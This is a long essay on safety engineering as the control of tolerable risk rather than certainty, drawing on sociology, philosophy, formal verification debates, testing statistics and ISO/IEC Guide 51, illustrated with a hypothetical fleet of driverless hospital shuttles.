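# Safety as Risk Control Rather Than Certainty in Autonomous and Networked Systems

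## What safety, security and certainty mean

Safety engineering deals with the harm machines can do to people, property and the environment. Safety engineers look for the ways a machine could cause harm, estimate how likely and how severe each kind of harm is, reduce the risk, and then ask whether society would accept the risk that remains. They do not promise that the machine will never hurt anyone. Lifts and airliners are run this way, and so are driverless cars and other machines whose software acts without a person supervising each move, though the method is harder to apply to them than to a lift.

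People outside the field often hear "safe" as a guarantee. German speakers have a particular reason to, because their single word *Sicherheit* covers safety, security and certainty. The sociologist Wolfgang Bonß set out these three meanings in a table in his chapter of *Zivile Sicherheit* (2011), edited by Zoche, Kaufmann and Haverkamp. Bauman (2009), in *Freudian civilisation revisited*, similarly divided the negative, *Unsicherheit*, into uncertainty, insecurity and un-safety. Engineers use the English words more narrowly than Bonß does, so this section gives both senses.

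| Word | Bonß's sense | Bonß's examples | Engineering sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Reliability of technical systems, leaving human influence aside | Seat belts, anti-lock brakes | Freedom from risk that is not tolerable, mainly the risk of accidents |
| Security | Public and social protection | Internal and external security of a state, health cover, a predictable course of life | Control of risk from deliberate attack |
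| Certainty | Assured knowledge | The standing of scientific findings | Knowledge that leaves no possibility of error |

Bonß and engineers differ most in what they mean by security. For Bonß, a question is one of security rather than safety as soon as it involves human influences. Engineers distinguish the two by intent, so a brake that wears out is a safety problem, while a brake that somebody has tampered with is a security problem. Bonß's idea of safety as reliability is also too narrow for engineers, because a part that always does what its designers intended can still injure someone in a situation they never thought of.

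Problems arise when safety is taken to mean certainty. Bonß points out that claiming to be certain about something insecure is contradictory, because the insecurity would be gone if anyone could settle the matter for good instead of estimating probabilities. Gottschalk-Mazouz (2019), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk and Uncertainty*, discusses German politicians who declare that the country's dams or nuclear plants are safe. They cannot mean that the chance of failure is zero. At most, they can mean what Gottschalk-Mazouz calls practical safety, which is when whatever might go wrong is so improbable, or would do so little damage, that it makes no difference to people's choices. People can wrongly believe they are practically safe, and neither mathematical proof nor testing can turn practical safety into certainty.

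### From order to risk

States took on technical safety early. Prussia, for example, issued an ordinance on steam boilers in 1831 because boilers kept bursting. Bonß argues that modern societies have come to experience safety as a problem of risk rather than a problem of order. A problem of order has one best solution, and finding it brings lasting safety. Solutions to a problem of risk are provisional. They create new insecurities or reveal existing ones, and people's standards rise in the meantime. The seat belt dates from 1903 and was still a rare extra around 1960, but by 2011 a car without anti-lock brakes, stability control and at least four airbags was considered unsafe.

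*Wandlungen in der interdisziplinären technikbezogenen Sicherheitsforschung* (Banse, 2021) describes a similar shift among researchers. Traditionally, safety researchers aimed to approach absolute safety step by step, until only a negligible remainder was left. More recent researchers assume that technology will always involve some indeterminacy and look for ways to plan for it.

Bonß's example is the anti-lock brake. When a driver brakes too hard, the wheels can lock, and a car with locked front wheels slides straight on however the driver steers. An anti-lock system senses when a wheel is about to lock, then releases and reapplies its brake many times a second so that the driver can still steer. Bonß writes that people at first considered this the optimal solution, and insurers gave discounts for it. The insurers soon withdrew the discounts because cars with the system turned out to have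 more accidents. Cars without it ran into the back of cars that had it, and drivers who felt protected took more risks.

That story is only partly right, at least for the United States, where insurers did withdraw discounts but for a different reason. USAA, then the country's fifth-largest car insurer, ended discounts of 5 to 10 percent because claims for cars with and without anti-lock brakes were virtually the same, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Insurers Doubt Value of Anti-Lock Brakes* (1995). The year before, the same newspaper's *Anti-Lock Brakes Slammed by Insurance Study* reported that an insurers' study had found equal claim frequencies and equal average payments. Carmakers attacked the study for its small sample.

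Bonß names no country but probably has Germany in mind, so evidence from American insurers cannot settle the point. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* reports a German experiment in which researchers in Munich randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with or without anti-lock brakes and collected accident data from 1981 to 1983. According to the summary in Evans (1998), *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic*, there was no overall difference in crash rates, though the two groups had different kinds of crash. The crashes that the system seemed to cause were milder than those it prevented.

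Later American data are more favourable to antilock brakes. *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs* (Kahane and Dang, 2009) analysed crashes from 1995 to 2007 for the US road safety agency. Cars with antilock brakes had 6 percent fewer crashes overall. The net effect on fatal crashes was close to zero because decreases in some types offset an increase in another. Fatal collisions with pedestrians, cyclists or animals fell by 13 percent and fatal collisions with other vehicles on wet roads fell by 12 percent, while fatal crashes in which the car left the road rose by 9 percent. Kahane and Dang say they have no convincing explanation for the rise.

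Evidence supports one of the two mechanisms Bonß gives, rear-end collisions, but is less clear on the other, riskier driving. Evans estimated that on wet roads the system cut the risk of hitting the car in front by about 32 percent and raised the risk of being hit from behind by about 30 percent, though the second figure has a wide margin of error. On riskier driving, the Munich researchers reported inattention among drivers who felt safer, whereas the American agency's research programme found little evidence that drivers became more aggressive.

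Bonß seems to be wrong about the accident totals, but his example still seems to support his point, because anti-lock brakes removed some ways of crashing and added others. What followed supports it even better, because it took a second invention to make up for a side effect of the first that nobody could explain. Carmakers later added electronic stability control, which brakes single wheels when a car starts to stray from the driver's intended course. An earlier evaluation by the agency had found that it cut fatal run-off-road crashes in cars by 36 percent. Kahane and Dang multiplied the effect of anti-lock brakes on these crashes (1.09) by that of stability control (0.64) and got roughly 0.70, so a car with both systems has about 30 percent fewer such crashes than a car with neither.

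### From hazard to harm

A steam boiler like those that worried the Prussians can illustrate the remaining terms. *Harm* is injury to people or damage to health, property or the environment. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, in this case water and steam under pressure. The hazard is present whenever the boiler is running, though it may hurt no one for years.

A hazard must combine with a situation to cause harm. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, set out the chain of definitions in ISO 26262, an international safety standard for road vehicles, which defines a *hazardous event* as a hazard combined with an operational situation. For the boiler, that might be pressure rising beyond what the shell can withstand while a stoker works beside it. The harm occurs when the shell bursts and steam scalds the stoker. If the pressure had risen in an empty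 building, the hazard would have been the same, but the harm would have been limited to a broken wall.

*Risk* is the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. Gottschalk-Mazouz distinguishes four everyday meanings of the word: that a harm is possible at all, how probable it is, how much damage it would do, and the product of probability and damage. If a hypothetical boiler has a 1 in 1,000 chance of bursting in a given year, and a burst would do 500,000 euros' worth of damage, the product is 500 euros a year. Such a figure depends on choices that people can dispute, such as whether to put a price on a life or which unit to measure risk by. Flying, for example, can be riskier than driving per hour but less risky per kilometre.

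The owner can now fit a relief valve, which lets steam out before the pressure gets too high. This is a *precaution*, a measure taken beforehand to make harm less likely or less severe. A plan for treating burns is a *remedy*, because it is for use after something has gone wrong. The valve may jam, and the risk that remains is called the *residual risk*. Banse cites a European machinery standard, EN ISO 12100, which divides residual risk into a part that engineers can estimate and a part that is unknown. Maintenance records may show how often valves jam, but they can't cover a flaw in the metal that no one yet knows how to look for. Banse observes that public disputes about technology are mostly about the unknown part. The boiler counts as safe when its residual risk is *tolerable*, which means that people accept it in that setting under their society's current values.

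The person who accepts a risk may not be the person it harms. Following the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, Bonß separates risk, which someone takes on by a decision, from danger, which befalls people whatever they decide. A merchant who sent a ship to sea took a risk, while for the sailors the voyage was more of a danger. Gottschalk-Mazouz objects that ordinary speech does not work like this, since people talk about the risk of a meteor strike and nobody says that a danger is 0.01 per year. Engineers likewise say "risk" in both cases. The objection is fair as a point about usage, but the difference between those who decide and those who bear the consequences remains.

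### What autonomy and networks add

An *autonomous system* is a machine whose software chooses actions without a person supervising each one. *Collective Reasoning for Safe Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes that such a system has to act in surroundings that were uncertain or not fully known when it was designed. Safety engineers used to be able to rely on a human as the last line of defence, such as a stoker watching a boiler's gauge, but *Ensuring Safe Autonomy* (2024) points out that they can no longer do so for future systems.

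Besides catching errors, human operators have usually been responsible for keeping a machine within its *operational design domain*, the conditions of place, weather, speed and traffic it was designed for. A pilot, for example, is supposed to keep out of extreme weather. Koopman and Widen argue that a driverless vehicle has to enforce such limits itself, and respond acceptably when a downpour arrives on a day with a sunny forecast. Detecting that the vehicle has left its domain can be harder than stopping it. If too few people in the training images wore yellow, the software may fail to recognise a construction worker in yellow as a person. Engineers call this a *functional insufficiency*, a shortfall in the specification or in technical capability that can cause harm without any failure.

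Gaps like this arise because the environment is open. Bonß borrows a distinction from the economist Frank Knight, who used the word "risk" only for measurable uncertainty. Throwing a die is a risk in this sense because the six possible results are known, even though nobody knows which one will come up. In most real situations, some of the possible outcomes are unknown. At a road junction, for example, engineers can list the lanes, signs and traffic lights, but according to *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023), it is practically impossible to determine every property that matters to a system working from camera images.

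Vehicles in a fleet that run the same software share its faults, whereas human drivers make their mistakes more or less one at a time. Koopman and Widen mention a driving automation system whose makers had programmed it to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour, which took a recall to correct. A shared network can have the same effect as shared software. In San Francisco in 2023, a line of robotaxis came to a standstill, reportedly because a concert on another street had overloaded the mobile phone network. When one such cause defeats several precautions at once, engineers call it a *common-cause failure*.

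A road vehicle's *safe state* is the condition it enters after a failure in order to keep risk low. This usually means standing still, which keeps risk low for the passengers but can increase it for others. The San Francisco fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with its work. None definitively led to injury, but a delayed fire engine puts the people waiting for it at risk.

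A network connection also gives attackers a way in. Banse lists several reasons why connected systems are easier to attack, including open networks, wireless links built from standardised components, and programs whose millions of lines inevitably contain weak points. An attacker who finds one weak point may be able to exploit it in every vehicle with the same software. Attackers can also choose the most harmful moment, whereas nobody chooses when a worn part fails. Safety and security are therefore hard to separate. Nordmann and Ripper (2019), in *Safety and Security*, see the growing dependence on vulnerable digital infrastructure as a reason to rethink what engineers are responsible for.

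### Fifty shuttles on a hospital campus

An imaginary fleet of fifty driverless shuttles illustrates these ideas. The shuttles carry patients, visitors and staff between the buildings of a large hospital, sharing the campus roads with delivery vans, ambulances and pedestrians, some of whom are slow or unwell. A mobile network links the shuttles to a control centre, whose staff can see each shuttle's location, speak to passengers and send help, but do not approve each manoeuvre. All fifty run the same software and receive updates over the same network. When a shuttle cannot handle a situation, it pulls over and stops. All figures given for the fleet are invented.

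These terms apply easily to the hospital's shuttles. A moving shuttle is a hazard, and its failure to detect a patient stepping off the kerb is part of a hazardous event. A network outage could halt the whole fleet, perhaps leaving a shuttle blocking the entrance to the emergency department, and someone who broke into the control centre's computers might do the same deliberately. The hospital's decision to run the shuttles exposes the patient to a risk the patient did not choose.

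Before the fleet carries passengers, the hospital and the fleet's operator have to identify what could cause harm on this campus and assess how likely and how severe that harm would be. Deliberate attacks need a separate assessment. Someone then has to decide how much risk is tolerable, choose precautions that keep the fleet within that limit, and plan remedies in case those precautions fail. The last step is the *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the fleet is acceptably safe for this use in this place.

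## Why neither proof nor testing gives certainty

Someone who wanted to be certain that the hospital's shuttles will never hurt anybody could try to prove it mathematically, or could test the shuttles until experience settled the question. A proof would make safety a necessary truth, one that could not have been otherwise. Testing could at best make it an empirical certainty, like the certainty that the sun will rise tomorrow. Engineers learn a great deal from both methods, but neither gives certainty, because a proof applies only to a description of the world and nobody can do enough testing.

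### Moral and absolute certainty

In *Das Streben nach Sicherheit* ("The Striving for Security"), Angehrn (1993) reads much of Western metaphysics as a search for security. Parmenides held that what truly exists never changes, Aristotle wanted principles about which nobody could be mistaken, and Descartes wanted an unshakeable foundation for knowledge. Angehrn distinguishes theoretical security, the certainty of well-founded knowledge, from practical security, the ability to rely on something when we act. A shuttle passenger needs practical security, which theoretical security may not provide.

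In *The Principles of Philosophy* (1644), Descartes calls a belief morally certain when it is sure enough to act on, even though it might be false. For example, people who have never been to Rome do not doubt that it is a city in Italy, though everyone who told them so could have been deceived. Similarly, someone who replaces each letter of a coded message with the next one in the alphabet and finds Latin words will not doubt that this is the key. The writer might have used another code and hidden another meaning, but the longer the message, the harder that is to believe.

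Something is absolutely certain only if it could not possibly be otherwise. Descartes granted this certainty to mathematical demonstrations and suggested that his physics might qualify too, because it followed in an unbroken series from the simplest principles. Later physicists abandoned most of that physics, including its claim that empty space is impossible. Even an unbroken chain of deductions can lead to false conclusions if the principles it starts from are wrong.

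Descartes also gives the example of a craftsman who makes two clocks that look the same and keep equally good time but have entirely different wheels inside. Nobody can tell them apart by watching the hands. Engineers who test software by watching what it does have the same difficulty, because two programs can agree in every test and still differ in a case that no test included.

Angehrn concludes that nobody can produce absolute security, however many safeguards they add, and that it is better to limit uncertainty and plan for it than to try to eliminate it. Engineers would mostly agree. But Angehrn also says that people must go beyond tolerating residual risks and accept contingency as a basic condition of life. That may be good advice on how to live, but whoever decides whether a shuttle may carry patients still needs to know how large the residual risk is.

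### What a proof about software establishes

*Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. The idea is almost as old as the computer. Turing and von Neumann each showed how to prove a small program correct, according to McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, and Floyd generalized their method in 1967. The engineer attaches claims to points in the program, such as "the total now equals the sum of the items read so far", and proves that whenever one claim holds, the next steps make the next claim hold. The proof covers every possible input, which testing can rarely do.

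Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, describe an automatic emergency brake in this way. Let S be the set of situations that the engineers count as safe. The brake is safe if EB(S) ⊆ S, meaning that emergency braking from any situation in S leads to another situation in S. For a hospital shuttle, S might contain every situation in which the shuttle can still stop before the nearest obstacle. A shuttle with speed v, reaction time t and deceleration a needs a stopping distance of

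d = vt + v²/2a

Suppose the shuttle moves at 5 metres per second (18 km/h), reacts in half a second and slows by 4 metres per second every second. These numbers are invented, like all the fleet's figures. The shuttle needs 5.6 metres to stop, travelling 2.5 metres before it starts braking and 3.1 metres while braking. Engineers could prove that the software always brakes while at least that much clear road remains, and therefore that the shuttle never hits a stationary object.

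Even with no mistake in the proof, a shuttle could still run into a parked wheelchair, because the proof assumes that the brakes grip, the sensors detect obstacles and the computer works as its manual describes. On ice, the deceleration might drop to 1 metre per second every second, which would increase the stopping distance to 15 metres. The sensors might also miss the wheelchair. Rueß and Burton mention lens flare, which distorts camera images, and manhole covers, which cause spurious radar reflections. The computer might not behave as the proof assumes either. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

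The specification can also be wrong. The driving system that was programmed to roll through stop signs did what its makers intended, so it would have passed a check against their intentions. The shuttle's specification covers stationary objects but not the patient who steps off the kerb two metres ahead.

Nobody knows how to write a formal specification for some components, such as one that must recognise a pedestrian in an array of pixels. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that engineers can sometimes avoid this problem by specifying the behaviour of the whole vehicle, for instance the distance it must keep from people. But the proof then depends on an assumption about how often the cameras fail to detect someone, and engineers can only get that rate from testing.

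### Fetzer and the program verifiers

In *Program verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer angered many computer scientists by arguing that the idea of verifying programs rests on an equivocation between algorithms and running programs. People can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a program running on a machine is physical, and people can find out how physical things behave only from experience. Fetzer concludes that a completely reliable method for guaranteeing a program's performance is "not even a theoretical possibility".

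Fetzer's main target was Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, who had written that all the consequences of executing a program can in principle be deduced from its text. The logician Jon Barwise quoted this remark in an article on the dispute, *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989). A reader then pointed out that the quotation had omitted Hoare's words "in any given environment". Barwise replied that the phrase did not settle the matter, since "environment" can mean either the physical surroundings or a mathematical description of them.

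Ten computer scientists, including the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, protested to the journal that had published the article. In their letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (1989), Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They wrote that nobody in the field had promised an absolute guarantee, and that the article's reasoning would also discredit most of theoretical computer science. In a reply printed below the letter, Fetzer insisted that Hoare had promised exactly that guarantee. He said verification was not useless, but that people should not pursue it in the false belief that it guarantees performance.

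Barwise summarises two replies from other critics who accepted that there is a gap between proof and machine but asked how much it matters. Bevier, Smith and Young argued that a physical logic gate behaves so much like its mathematical counterpart that the objection is inconsequential. They saw verification as a physical science that aims at accurate predictions. Dobson and Randell argued that verifiers had oversold their work and that Fetzer had mistaken evidence that a program will work for an explanation of why it must. In their view, a proof shows only that certain kinds of error cannot occur.

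In *Fetzer*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, Ladkin (2019) refutes the claim that nobody can prove anything about a running program. Every program on every real machine meets a specification that is logically true, such as "the brake is on or it is not on", and the proof takes one step. But a specification that every program meets is no use to a passenger. A useful one has to exclude something that could physically happen, and then the proof depends on physical assumptions again.

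In the same *Fetzer* thread, Crocker (2019) made the more practical argument that a specification should contain fewer mistakes than the program that implements it, because it should be much shorter. That is a good reason to verify software, but a proof cannot catch the mistakes that remain in the specification.

Barwise's own diagnosis seems the best of these. Both sides were prone to what Barwise calls the Fallacy of Identification, confusing a mathematical model with the thing it models. Program verification is applied mathematics, so its theorems apply to a real system only as well as the model fits that system. Models fit computers well because people build computers to behave like them, but they fit users and surroundings much less well. Barwise writes that many faults in finished programs come from situations nobody anticipated, and that modelling the computer or the solar system "is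 a piece of cake" compared with modelling a user.

Fetzer's conclusion holds for a driverless shuttle, more because it operates among pedestrians and weather than because of its circuits. Verification is still useful. Paulson (2025), in *Program verification is not all-or-nothing*, objects to the idea that a verifier knows nothing until the last step and then knows everything. Engineers who try to prove the braking claim have to write down a deceleration, and may then notice that nobody has measured the brakes on the steep ramp by the car park.

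### Guaranteed safe AI

The argument has returned with AI. Dalrymple and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argue that tests alone cannot justify enough confidence in AI systems that could do great damage. They propose *guaranteed safe AI*, which has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then produces, relative to the world model, either a proof that the system meets the specification or an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

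The definition is weaker than the name suggests. A limit on the probability of harm counts as a guarantee, and the specification is supposed to express how much risk society accepts, so the approach is a form of risk control with stricter evidence.

Dalrymple and colleagues imagine a driverless vehicle with a ranked set of rules and a world model made up of traffic scenarios. While the vehicle drives, monitors check whether the model's assumptions still hold. If they do not, a backup system takes over, which has fewer rules to follow and relies on weaker assumptions about the surroundings. On the hospital campus, a monitor might detect ice from wheel slip and halve the shuttle's speed, which would cut its stopping distance on ice from 15 metres to 4.4 metres.

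People are harder to model than ice. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model can contain a set of things a person might do, rather than a single prediction, and the verifier has to show that the specification holds for each of them. Allowing for more behaviours makes the shuttle more cautious. At 5 metres per second it takes 1.75 seconds to stop, and someone walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 2.6 metres in that time. If the model allows anyone to turn into the road at any moment, the shuttle has to slow down for everybody within 2.6 metres of its path, which on a busy campus means most of the day. If the model assumes that people on the pavement stay there, the shuttle can keep moving, but the guarantee no longer covers a patient who steps into the road.

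In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects that the proposal only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the real world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, adds that we have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules for physics, chemistry and biology. Even with such rules, getting accurate enough data to apply them would be very difficult. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which defends the proposal, calls these the two most substantive critiques.

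Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the complaint that the world is too complex, and one of their three answers is that the guarantee can allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the proof covers n steps, then the specification holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A shuttle that makes ten decisions a second for ten hours takes 360,000 steps a day. If ε is one in a million, the specification is guaranteed to hold for a full day with a probability of only about 70 percent. Raising that to 99.9 percent would require an ε below 3 in a billion. The true probability is higher than the bound, because a wrong model does not always lead to harm. But someone has to justify the value of ε, and for a machine that operates among people, the evidence comes mostly from experience.

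Another answer is that an AI system capable of threatening humanity would have to plan reliably, so accurate world models must be possible. This argument does not apply to shuttles, which are dangerous because they can misread a scene. It may not help much with powerful AI either, because a guarantee needs a model that is accurate for every possible route to harm, while a system trying to cause harm needs accuracy along only one.

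The best argument given for world models is that every safety strategy depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks testing needs no assumptions, but a weaker one to Hatfield-Dodds, because a list of what could go wrong also makes assumptions explicit and takes less work.

The history of theory in engineering supports the proposal. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper theoretical understanding later brought the rate below 0.4 percent per decade. That is roughly a sixtyfold improvement, but it does not give certainty about any one bridge.

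### Cheaper proofs

For a long time, the main practical objection to verification was the labour it required. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in 1979, as Barwise recounts, that proofs about programs are so long and boring that nobody would check them the way mathematicians check one another's work. Computers can now do the checking, and AI systems have begun to write the proofs. In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues still described proving even fairly simple properties of software as a heavy burden because it took highly specialised labour, but they thought developers might train AI systems to do much of it.

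People can trust a computer-checked proof without reading the proof itself, because they can inspect the program that checks it instead. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that such a program can be as short as a few hundred lines. People still have to read the statement being proved to make sure it is the one they wanted.

Cost is therefore becoming a weaker objection to proof. An operator may soon be able to afford proofs about a shuttle's braking software that would once have taken specialists years, but testing how well the brakes grip on wet leaves is as slow as before. A theorem about whole numbers needs no such tests, because mathematicians do not have to check whether whole numbers behave like their model.

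The main public programme built on these ideas has changed course twice. ARIA (2025), a British government research agency, announced that AI progress had outpaced the expectations behind its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple directed. The agency said it would stop investing in specialised AI systems and expand its mathematical toolkit instead. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* describes fleets of AI agents that use this toolkit to produce verified artefacts at unprecedented speed. ARIA then announced on its *Safeguarded AI* page that the programme's applications, originally meant for physical systems, would focus on cybersecurity. This moves the effort towards problems that lie largely inside computers, where models are most accurate, but it does not show that guarantees for physical machines are out of reach.

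### How much a clean record shows

Testing needs no world model, or at least no explicit one. Suppose that a system fails with probability p in each trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure probability of p or more with 95 percent confidence, the testers need so many clean trials that a system this bad would manage them at most 5 percent of the time:

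(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so

n ≈ 3/p

To show with 95 percent confidence that a system's failure rate is below p, testers need about 3/p trials without a failure. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a door sensor that must fail less than once in 100 uses, that means about 300 trials. For 99 percent confidence, testers need about 4.6/p trials without a failure, or 460 for the sensor. If one failure occurs, they need about 4.7/p trials in total for 95 percent confidence, or 470 for the sensor.

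People can easily expect too much of a clean test record. Dalrymple and colleagues write that if an autonomous vehicle drives a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. That "probably" is weak, because a vehicle that averages one failure per million miles has a 37 percent chance of driving a million miles without any. At 95 percent confidence, the record supports only a failure rate below three per million miles.

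Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this arithmetic to deaths on the road. Americans were dying at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which driverless cars would have to cover without a single death to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years. To pin down the death rate to within 20 percent, the cars would need 8.8 billion miles. (How far real fleets have driven is a matter for a later section.)

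The test is also hard to pass. Cars exactly as safe as human drivers would cause an average of three deaths over 275 million miles, so they would finish without a death only 5 percent of the time. Cars twice as safe would pass 22 percent of the time, and cars ten times as safe would pass 74 percent of the time. A death during the test is therefore poor evidence that the cars are worse than human drivers.

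If each of the fifty shuttles drove 100 kilometres a day, the fleet would cover about 1.8 million kilometres a year and would need about 240 years to reach Kalra and Paddock's distance. Showing that the fleet injures people less than once per million kilometres would take about 20 months, provided it injured nobody in that time. Testing works well for harms that would occur often if the system were bad, but deaths are too rare.

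### One failure in a billion hours

For failures that could bring down an airliner, aircraft engineers usually set a stricter target of less than one per billion (10⁹) flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take 3 billion hours without such a failure. That is about 340,000 years for one machine running day and night, or about 6,800 years for fifty.

Software's failure rate falls as programmers find and fix faults. Butler and Finelli (1993) found, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, that extrapolating from this decline also requires far too much testing.

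Redundancy can reduce the testing needed, but only if the channels fail independently, and Butler and Finelli argued that experiments cannot establish independence at the level required. If two channels are independent and each fails in one hour out of 32,000, both fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. Fifty machines could test one such channel in about eleven weeks. But if a shared misunderstanding makes both channels fail together in just one hour out of 10 million, the system fails a hundred times as often as its target allows, and detecting this would take tens of millions of hours of testing.

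Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar result from another direction. They asked what someone should believe about a system after watching it run for t hours without a failure. If the observer began with no opinion, treating every failure rate as equally plausible, the probability that the system survives another s hours is

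t / (t + s)

When s equals t, this probability is one half, so a thousand hours without failure give even odds of surviving the next thousand, but only about one chance in a thousand of surviving the next million. Anyone who is confident of a million failure-free hours after a thousand hours of testing must have been nearly that confident before the testing began. Littlewood and Strigini considered possible sources of such confidence, including the quality of the development process and experience with similar products, and found none strong enough.

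In practice, assessors combine several kinds of evidence. According to KANBrief's *Is product safety compatible with complex, artificial intelligence?* (2021), from a German body for occupational safety and standardisation, engineers in the nuclear and aerospace industries have long used structured arguments that yield "strong circumstantial evidence (but not absolute proof)". This resembles the moral certainty of Descartes's code-breaker, who grows surer as more of the letter makes sense. KANBrief adds that someone would first have to show that the criteria behind such arguments are complete and reliable, and that nobody had yet done this for machine learning.

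### When the record stops counting

The rule of three also assumes that the trials resemble later use, that they are independent, that somebody notices every failure, and that p stays the same. Fifty shuttles crossing the campus on the same dry morning face much the same conditions, so their kilometres provide less evidence than fifty independent samples would. A year of trials with a mild winter provides little evidence about driving on ice. Dalrymple and colleagues note that human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous vehicles once they are used to them, in which case an earlier safety record might no longer apply. Engineers can add kilometres in a simulator, but these are evidence only if the simulated campus matches the real one, so simulation has the same problem as the world model.

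A software update changes the system, and Rueß and Burton list updates after release among the things that make such systems hard to assess. Strictly speaking, each update resets the count of kilometres without failure to zero, because the old record belongs to a different program, even if the shuttle looks the same from outside. If the operator updates the shuttles every month, each version covers about 150,000 kilometres, and a month without failures only shows that failures are rarer than one in 50,000 kilometres.

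Engineers can reasonably argue that most updates change very little, and that a new door chime should not invalidate years of experience, but this argument depends on how sure they are that the change is harmless. Suppose they are 99 percent sure, and that in the remaining 1 percent of cases the update introduces a fault that kills someone once in a million kilometres. The update then adds an expected one death per 100 million kilometres, which is more than the American rate for human drivers that Kalra and Paddock started from, about 0.7 per 100 million kilometres.

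Proofs are easier to repeat than road tests after an update. A computer can recheck the theorem about the braking software, perhaps overnight, whereas driving another 275 million miles would take much longer. But if the update retrained the network that recognises pedestrians, the engineers have to test it again, because there was never a theorem about recognising pedestrians to recheck.

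## Safety defined as tolerable risk

Neither proof nor testing can rule out harm, so somebody has to decide how much risk the hospital should accept. Standards bodies define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, which makes this decision part of the definition. A shuttle fleet can therefore be safe even if it injures someone every few years, or unsafe even if it has never injured anyone. Engineers generally accept the definition, but some philosophers and, more recently, some specialists in driverless cars think it leaves out something important.

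### Measuring risk and judging safety

William Lowrance gave an early account of the idea in *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976), which came out of a study for the US National Academy of Sciences. *Public safety* (Davis, 1976), an editorial in *Physics Today*, presented the book's central point to physicists. Scientists and engineers can measure or estimate a risk, but they cannot evaluate safety, because calling a product safe means that its risk is acceptable. The public or its representatives decide whether a risk is acceptable once scientists and engineers have made it known.

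Suppose the hospital's engineers estimate that the shuttles will injure one person every two years. They can defend that estimate, but their training gives them no special authority to judge whether it is low enough.

Davis uses nuclear power as an example. In 1976 policymakers could not judge how safe it was compared with coal and other energy sources, because nobody had completed the analyses of their risks and benefits. If that comparison matters, whether a reactor counts as safe depends on the alternatives as well as the reactor itself. People might accept a reactor over a dirty coal plant but reject it once a cleaner source became available.

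The division of labour is less clear than Davis suggests, because someone has to choose what to count before anyone can measure a risk, as the earlier comparison of flying and driving showed. An engineer who counts only deaths will report a much smaller risk than one who also counts broken hips, which matter a great deal on a hospital campus. The distinction is still useful because it makes it harder to present a value judgment as a measurement.

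### Guide 51

The best-known version of the definition is in Guide 51, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish for the committees that write other standards. The introduction to the first edition, ISO/IEC's *Guidelines for the inclusion of safety aspects in standards* (1990), distinguishes evaluating risk from judging safety, much as Lowrance did. It describes evaluating a risk as an empirical scientific activity, and says that judging safety depends on factors such as a society's social, economic and educational background. It also states, "There can be no absolute safety."

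The definition has changed little since. The 1990 edition defined safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm", which the committee took from an earlier guide to general terms. The second edition, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (1999), shortened this to "freedom from unacceptable risk", expanded the definition of harm to include damage to the environment, and added a definition of tolerable risk based on society's current values. The third edition, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", with a note that "acceptable" and "tolerable" mean the same thing in the Guide.

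Both later editions tell committees to review the tolerable level when new technology or knowledge makes improvements affordable. A product can therefore stop being safe without changing, as roughly happened to cars without anti-lock brakes. The 2014 edition also puts more emphasis on vulnerable people. Designers have to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, including the predictable behaviour of children, old people and people with disabilities. On the campus, a confused patient wandering along the shuttle lane is foreseeable, so the operator must account for that patient even though pedestrians should use the pavement.

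All three editions discourage "safe" and "safety" as labels, because people are likely to take them as a guarantee. A committee should write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet". In 1999 ISO/IEC said to avoid such labels because they add no useful information, but in 2014 it limited this advice to cases where they add none. It also corrected the 1999 edition's recommended term "non-slip floor-covering", which itself sounds like a guarantee, to "slip resistant".

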